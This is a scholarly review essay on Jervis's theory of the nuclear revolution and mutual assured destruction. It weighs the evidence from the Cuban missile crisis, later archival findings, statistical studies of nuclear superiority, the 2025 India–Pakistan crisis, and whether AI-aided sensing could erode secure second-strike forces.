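This is Schelling's inequality for threats, applied to each side in turn. The limit it gives corresponds to resolve, which Powell (2003) defines in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that a state will run to prevail.

| State | Value of the stake (*v*) | Cost of disaster (*D*) | Highest risk it will run |
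|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| Defender | 3 | 100 | about 2.9% |
| Challenger facing a larger enemy arsenal | 1 | 110 | about 0.9% |
| Challenger with effective damage limitation | 1 | 20 | about 4.8% |

With equal arsenals, the defender can outlast the challenger because it cares three times as much. If the defender builds enough extra weapons to do 10 percent more damage, the challenger's limit falls only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. These numbers support Jervis's point about superiority.

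In the last row, a challenger that could cut its own losses from 100 to 20 would accept more risk than the defender, so defending the status quo would no longer be an advantage. The two sides would accept equal risk if the challenger cut its losses to about 33. Jervis's claim about superiority therefore fails if damage limitation works well. That is a high standard, because against arsenals as large as those of the Cold War, destroying nearly all of the enemy's warheads would not have been enough. Powell, writing about defenses against small nuclear powers, likewise expects missile defense to have modest effects unless it is very good. He adds that a defended state may face a greater danger of nuclear attack, because it will press harder in a crisis.

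In the formula, *v* is the difference between prevailing and giving way, so it is very large for a government that expects giving way to mean conquest or overthrow. If *v* reaches 100 while *D* is still 100, the state will accept an even chance of disaster. The one-in-twenty risk that ought to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe might therefore not restrain a state that feared for its survival.

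No leader could measure these quantities, and Jervis called the chance of rapid escalation impossible to quantify, so limits of 1 and 2.9 percent are easily confused. In Powell's model, no crisis occurs when both sides know which is more resolute, because the less resolute side gives way before any danger arises. Crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. The defending side in Jervis's argument should therefore usually prevail, but mostly without a crisis, and the crises that do occur will tend to be those in which its advantage is unclear.

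### The predictions and the evidence for them

Jervis listed what should follow if nuclear weapons had the influence his theory gives them (p. 45). The superpowers would be at peace, and crises between them would be rare. Neither side would be eager to push a bargaining advantage to the limit. The status quo would be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes would not be closely related to the nuclear or conventional balance.

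In 1989 the record seemed to support the theory. The United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other since 1945, and the most powerful states had never before gone so long without a war among themselves. The superpowers had also gone more than a quarter of a century without a severe crisis, unless one counted the Middle East crisis of 1973. The book opens with Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's joint statement of November 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought."

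In 1988 Jervis listed several less reassuring cases elsewhere. Syria had nearly pushed Israel, a nuclear power, off the Golan Heights in 1973, Soviet and Chinese troops had skirmished on their border, and China had attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally. None of these was a clash between two states that could each have destroyed the other after suffering a first strike, so they are not direct evidence against a theory about MAD. They do suggest that nuclear weapons alone give a state much less protection than MAD would, according to the theory.

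The absence of war is weak evidence because many things could explain it. Green mentions the division of the world between two powers, the later dominance of one, and economic interdependence. The prediction about political outcomes is more useful because someone who believes in nuclear superiority would expect the opposite.

Jervis argued in the French article that Soviet ambitions had not grown with the Soviet arsenal. Moscow was bolder in the late 1940s, when the military balance probably favored it least, than later. It did intervene more in the Third World in the middle and late 1970s, after reaching nuclear parity, but Carter administration officials, when asked, said a more favorable military balance would not have made them resist harder. The Soviets then caused less trouble under Reagan than under Carter, although the balance had hardly changed. This evidence is suggestive, but it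 covers only a few periods, and much else differed between them. Former officials may also not know, or not want to say, what would have made them resist harder.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Jervis's most detailed evidence came from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States had a large nuclear advantage and overwhelming naval superiority around Cuba. If either had been decisive, Kennedy could have held out for everything he wanted. Instead he gave Khrushchev a 24-hour deadline and a private assurance that American missiles would soon be out of Turkey. Evidence that had emerged by the late 1980s suggested he might have conceded more. Jervis therefore read the outcome as a compromise. He thought the possibility of losing one or two American cities was enough to stop Kennedy from going beyond his minimum aim of getting Soviet nuclear forces out of Cuba.

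Kennedy seems to have worried less about Khrushchev's intentions than about something going wrong. When an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed over the Soviet Union during the crisis, he remarked that "there is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." The head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and long-range missiles, sent his alert orders uncoded, which Soviet listeners could have taken as a provocation. When Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba, officials in Washington assumed that Moscow had chosen a showdown. Well-informed Russians said in 1987 that the local commander had acted on his own and surprised the Kremlin.

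This is good evidence that leaders fear losing control and that the fear makes them more willing to settle, but it is weaker evidence about MAD. On the usual rough dating, the Soviet Union did not have a secure second-strike force until several years later, and Kennedy was cautious anyway. His caution supports Jervis against people who believed in superiority, but it also suggests that a small and vulnerable arsenal may be frightening enough to make leaders cautious, in which case mutual second-strike capability matters less than the book says. Khrushchev also removed his missiles, as a believer in American superiority would have expected.

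In a wider study, *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), Alexander George and Richard Smoke found that nearly all states that challenged deterrence had believed they could calculate the risks and keep the unacceptable ones under control. This fits Jervis's theory well, since he argued that the danger of rapid escalation discourages this belief, though it cannot rule it out. But the finding concerns only cases where deterrence failed. Without knowing how often leaders held the same belief and did not mount a challenge, we cannot tell from it how much deterrence nuclear weapons added.

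### Would peace have held without nuclear weapons?

The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), agreed that peace between the superpowers was solid but denied that nuclear weapons had produced it. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, mostly without nuclear weapons, and he argued that nobody who remembered it wanted another. The superpowers, the only two countries able to start a new world war, had both won the last one and were reasonably content with the result. Soviet ideology favored revolution and subversion over invading major powers. Leaders everywhere also believed that a small war could grow into an intolerable one, whether or not it became nuclear.

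Mueller argued that Stalin had reason to fear American industry as well as the bomb, so the bomb alone did not keep the Red Army out of Western Europe. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, among many other supplies, and was producing so much that it closed some munitions plants before the end of 1943. If Soviet leaders had overrun Western Europe, they would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, holding new territory but unable to stop the United States from mobilizing and wearing them down.

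Jervis answered in the same issue of *International Security*, beginning with the scale of destruction. Mueller had compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and the fifth, which sensible people avoid equally. Jervis pointed out that most people in the defeated Axis countries had survived and that many went on to prosper. He contrasted this with Charles de Gaulle's 1960 warning that nuclear war would leave both sides without laws, cities, culture, cradles or tombs.

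He also argued that conventional war does not ruin everyone. Germany and Japan lost their regimes in 1945, but the Soviet Union gained enormously in power and prestige, and its leaders may have thought that these gains, along with their survival, justified the losses. He had mocked officials for asking who would come out ahead in a nuclear war, but without nuclear weapons the question would make sense again.

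Jervis's best argument is about speed. A conventional war takes years to do damage on the scale of the world wars, and a government that finds its losses too heavy can try to negotiate before then. It may also hope to win before losses mount, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967. For years most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe or the Persian Gulf without heavy losses. Jervis thought that if the Soviets had driven American forces off the continent, Washington might have made peace rather than refight the Second World War. Nuclear weapons make it much harder to believe that a government could negotiate or win in time, because that much damage could come within days or hours.

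Mueller's argument therefore depends heavily on whether the United States would have fought its way back into Europe, and whether Soviet leaders would have expected it to. His comparison with Japan gives him little support, because Japan attacked in 1941 despite America's industrial strength. Mueller can fairly answer that Stalin had seen Japan lose. But as that memory faded, a later Soviet leader with a promising plan for a short war might have been less deterred by it.

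Jervis and Mueller disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jervis agreed that modern states had less to gain from war, that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied and that Hitler had been exceptional in the risks he would take. His one objection was that satisfied states have still gone to war because each thought its safety required it. Nuclear weapons make such wars less likely, since no one can see mutual devastation as a way of becoming safe. No one can know how the Cold War would have gone without them, but Mueller seems right that neither superpower badly wanted a world war, so the weapons had less to prevent than many people supposed. Jervis has the better case on crises and on the defense of allies, where a leader might have gambled on a short war if there had been no nuclear weapons.

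## How the claims have fared since 1989

*The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* won the Grawemeyer Award in 1990, just as the rivalry it described was ending. In Gavin's roundtable, Nina Tannenwald guesses that the book has appeared on almost every university reading list about nuclear weapons. Supporters and critics of the theory of the nuclear revolution still usually start from the book.

### The archives

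Jervis held a security clearance while he was developing the argument, but most records of American and Soviet nuclear planning were still closed to scholars. Brendan Green and Austin Long have since examined many of them and found that American leaders spent much of the Cold War trying to escape MAD, and that some Soviet leaders doubted they were in it.

Green's book covers American policy from 1969 to 1979. Scott Sagan, reviewing it in a second roundtable in the same journal, accepts its main finding that the US government never fully agreed to give up counterforce, or to leave its population exposed, for the sake of stability. Officials could not be sure that their bombers, missiles and submarines would stay safe as technology changed, and intelligence agencies told them that Soviet leaders might think a nuclear war survivable. Officials also feared that a democracy would lose a race in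 numbers against a command economy. They therefore used arms control to cap the numbers but kept their freedom to improve the weapons, where the United States was ahead. Jervis had blamed the competition on conventionalization, but the officials Green describes had a better reason to compete, because they doubted that the stalemate was real or would last.

Sagan thinks Green overestimates how far civilians controlled the war plans. Nixon's 1974 directive was supposed to let a president spare Soviet cities in a limited strike. But the military staff who chose the targets had defined "city" so that the strike would still have obliterated them, and Pentagon civilians did not find out until the 1980s. This is strong evidence for Jervis's doubts about controlled nuclear war, since a president who ordered restraint would not have got it.

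The Soviet records are stronger evidence against Jervis's argument. In a 1980s memorandum that Long quotes, a senior adviser to the Soviet Ministry of Defense estimated that the country's land-based missile force could hit 80 enemy targets in retaliation. The adviser expected the figure to reach 100 by 1995 and 150 by 2000, still short of the 200 that Soviet planners thought they needed. American intelligence reviewers came to a similar view in a study declassified in 2015. They judged that the Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic weapons in the late 1970s but that a surprise attack could have caught the force in a highly vulnerable state.

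Soviet leaders also worried about whether anyone would be able to give the order. Only the general secretary could authorize nuclear use, and the Communist Party had no settled order of succession. When Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Soviet officers worried about who could order a reply to an American attack. Moscow responded to the problem by building Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could release the weapons without a further order once leaders had switched it on. Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, feared that Washington might be planning a surprise attack and ordered the KGB to look for signs of one. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, thought the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms "for a generation or two" because it was so far behind in computers.

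Still, 80 targets is within the range that Glaser thinks is enough to bring down a society, though he and the Soviet adviser may have had different kinds of target in mind. In 1962 the danger to one or two cities had been enough to restrain Kennedy. The memorandum gives no reason to think that the United States could have won a nuclear war. But the book now looks wrong on two other points. Jervis expected secure arsenals to ease the security dilemma, and he was confident that Moscow could keep up wherever it mattered. Soviet leaders with thousands of warheads were nevertheless frightened by American improvements, and by the estimates Long cites they were spending between 16 and 25 percent of national output on the competition.

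Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the argument more general in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). As Glaser reports it, they hold that new technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy, and that states will try to break a stalemate if they think they can. They accept that a country with considerable resources can keep its forces survivable, though with much expense and effort. Even states that remain in MAD would then keep competing, because each has to work to stay there. Glaser objects that a rational state might protect its own retaliatory force without trying to threaten its rival's, particularly if it would remain highly vulnerable whatever it did. Green's documents suggest that American officials did not show this restraint, though it may have been wise.

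Jervis replied to this research in 2020, the year before he died. He conceded that he and others, including Waltz, had simply assumed that two countries with missiles, bombers and submarines both had secure forces and could easily keep them. He also conceded that he had paid little attention to technology, ignored Soviet weaknesses in the systems that supported the weapons, and underestimated how much American leaders hoped to escape MAD. But he pointed out that if Soviet planners had to assume the worst, so did American planners, who could not count on their own sensors and weapons working as intended.

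Jervis kept the political claim. He argued that, whatever weapons they bought, leaders on both sides treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster when they took positions, bargained and tried to avoid crises. He said none of the new research disputed this. The Reagan administration was one possible exception he mentioned, since it may have been readier to provoke the Soviet Union militarily because it believed American superiority would discourage a dangerous response. The documents that might settle the question were still secret.

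Jervis also admitted to "significant tension between the prescriptive and descriptive aspects" of his analysis. He was urging leaders to accept MAD, which would have been unnecessary if it already governed what they did. He had mentioned the problem in 1989 but had not dwelt on it, partly because he was trying to win a political argument and thought that drawing attention to officials' rejection of the theory would make this harder. After these concessions, the theory can still explain why leaders are careful when war seems possible, but it does not explain the weapons they buy.

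### Does the superior side win?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks the officials were right. H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for reviews of work in international relations, describes the title of his 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, as a deliberate counter to Jervis. Kroenig made his statistical case in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which examined 52 crisis dyads (pairs of opposing nuclear-armed states) and found that the state with the superior arsenal was more likely to win. He agrees with Schelling and Jervis that a nuclear crisis is a contest in risk-taking, but he adds that a state expecting to suffer less in a war will run more risk, so superiority increases resolve. This effect would matter much only if leaders were sensitive to differences in damage that Jervis thought too small to notice beside the total.

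The 52 observations come from 26 disputes, each of which Kroenig counted once from each side. That is a small sample, and Higgins et al. found in *Survivability Not Superiority* that the result disappeared under reasonable changes to the statistical model. Jervis objected in 2020 that Kroenig's measures of the nuclear balance were too crude to be useful. He also thought some of the confrontations were too far below the nuclear threshold to be relevant.

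Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann had a related complaint about the data. Kroenig drew his cases from the International Crisis Behavior data set, a standard catalog of crises, and about 85 percent of the crises in it involve no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo. The Soviet Union denounced the rescue, but neither superpower had threatened the other. The catalog lists the episode as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union.

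Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, used a different list, of 210 episodes of compellence between 1918 and 2001. In each, a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force to get it. Some demands came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Their estimates account for the stakes, conventional power and earlier conflict between the two states.

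| Measure | Challengers with nuclear weapons | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (challengers without them) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other cases) |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (challengers without them) |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% (challengers without them) |

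The difference between 29 and 41 percent is not statistically significant, so nuclear weapons may not have hurt these challengers, but they provided no measurable help. The challengers were also not noticeably more willing to take military risks. However, nuclear-armed states succeeded only ten times in all, too few to rule out a modest advantage.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that the studies use different explanatory variables and different outcomes. He compared nuclear states with each other and asked who won, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with all others and asked whether the target obeyed. A state with nuclear superiority could win a crisis by refusing to move, and that victory would not appear in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Neither study is a close test of Jervis's claim, which concerns states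 in MAD. In most of the failed threats on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list, a nuclear power threatened a country without nuclear weapons, such as Iran, Serbia or Argentina.

States also choose which crises to enter, which creates a selection problem. *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, an article in the online publication Good Authority, puts the rate of attempted compellence at about one in 1,000 opportunities for nuclear-armed states and one in 16,000 for others. Nuclear states succeed in about one in 5,000 opportunities and others in one in 69,000. Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of about 20 percent for nuclear states and 23 percent for the rest, so nuclear states gain more often only because they try more often. The article treats their greater willingness to try as a benefit of the weapons. It may be, but nuclear states also tend to have large conventional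 forces and interests in many places, and we cannot tell from these rates alone whether the weapons, the forces or the interests lead them to make more threats.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, draw a different conclusion from selection effects. They argue that when both sides can foresee a nuclear threat, a state that would be frightened by the nuclear balance has usually backed down already. The states that stay in the crisis are well matched in commitment and capability, so the balance does not predict the winner, and the outcome depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. If the threat is a surprise, the target has not yet taken the balance into account, so a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat.

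In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. Three plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat to the Soviet Union over Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Only 12 percent of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and 17 percent of Kroenig's cases, involved a nuclear compellent threat. Ten cases are too few to support much confidence in a 30 percent success rate. Still, on the usual dating, none of the three targets that gave way had a secure second-strike force. Like Jervis, Downes and Glaser also reject the idea that having more weapons matters when both sides have large, survivable arsenals.

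In *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, Alexandre Debs (2026) considers the case in which the arsenals may not be survivable. He objects that the theory of the nuclear revolution proves superiority useless only by assuming that the nuclear balance has no military effect. In his game-theoretic model, the balance can matter militarily, and a state may be able to escape the stalemate. Even so, greater nuclear capability clearly improves security only in narrow circumstances. If it increases the advantage of striking first, or if the stalemate is fragile, it may win a state better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster. This supports Jervis where the archival evidence most weakens his argument, because American officials could have been right that the balance was delicate and still have been unwise to seek superiority.

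### India and Pakistan in 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 bears on two predictions Jervis made in 1989, that crises would be rare and that the status quo would be fairly easy to maintain. Christopher Clary reconstructs the events in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). On April 22 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on May 7 struck nine sites, two of them in cities in Pakistani Punjab that many people had thought too sensitive for India to attack. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft that day. Both sides then launched drone attacks, and on the last night Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles and India hit at least eleven sites, including an air base near Pakistan's capital. The United States helped bring about a ceasefire on May 10, by which time fewer than 200 people had died.

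Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count this as the sixth militarized crisis between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Clary expects later crises to be worse.

The prediction about the status quo held up better. Neither country took territory from the other. India avoided Pakistani military targets in its first strikes, no piloted aircraft appears to have crossed into the other side's airspace, and there was less open nuclear signaling than in many earlier crises. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes de-escalation in such crises to the two sides' shared fear of nuclear war, which makes each confident that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and such a war. But India did set out to change Pakistan's belief that its heartland was safe from retaliation. Jervis had also warned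 that the defender's advantage would be less reliable when each side could see itself as the defender, as India could against terrorism and Pakistan against air strikes.

India and Pakistan do not clearly meet the condition of MAD. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India had 190 warheads in 2026, twelve of them at sea, according to CISS, a Pakistani research institute. South Asian Voices (2026) puts Pakistan's total at around 170. Rabia Akhtar, in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, writes that both countries have "assured capabilities" but that India lacks the operational redundancy of more mature nuclear powers. Ifri's *Stability Under Pressure* includes a Pakistani view that Pakistan is still working to make its second strike credible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* says that estimates of Pakistan's forces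 are less certain than those for most nuclear-armed countries.

Each country could probably do terrible damage after being attacked, but it is much less clear that each could do nearly as much as it could by striking first. Glaser says only that mutual vulnerability might come to define the pair. Their crises therefore do not refute a theory about MAD, though they are a good reason not to expect smaller or less secure arsenals to make crises rare.

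### Whether MAD will last

Glaser thinks technology has favored retaliation over disarming attacks. Only a few weapons have to survive for a country to retaliate, and a rich country that feels threatened can afford to build more, so an attacker would have to destroy an even higher proportion. Suppose a state hides 20 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and with 40 launchers it falls to about 13 percent. But the chances may not be independent. A breakthrough in sensing could expose many launchers at once, and adding more of the same kind would then help much less.

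The main worry about artificial intelligence is that it might pick out hidden nuclear forces from large amounts of sensor data. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), doubted that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence, since an attacker would need extraordinary confidence of success and its rival could take countermeasures. A very large lead in AI would be more dangerous, because the leading country's ability to find weapons might improve faster than its rival's ability to hide them. The rival might also fear this before it was true, much as Soviet leaders feared American computers in the 1980s. Glaser expects most of Jervis's predictions about peace, crises and bargaining to hold between states that are in a condition of mutual assured destruction but doubt it will last, with arms racing the possible exception. The late Cold War fits that expectation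 fairly well, though it is only one case and Gorbachev responded to losing the competition with reform. Long points out that a more hawkish Soviet leader might have chosen differently.
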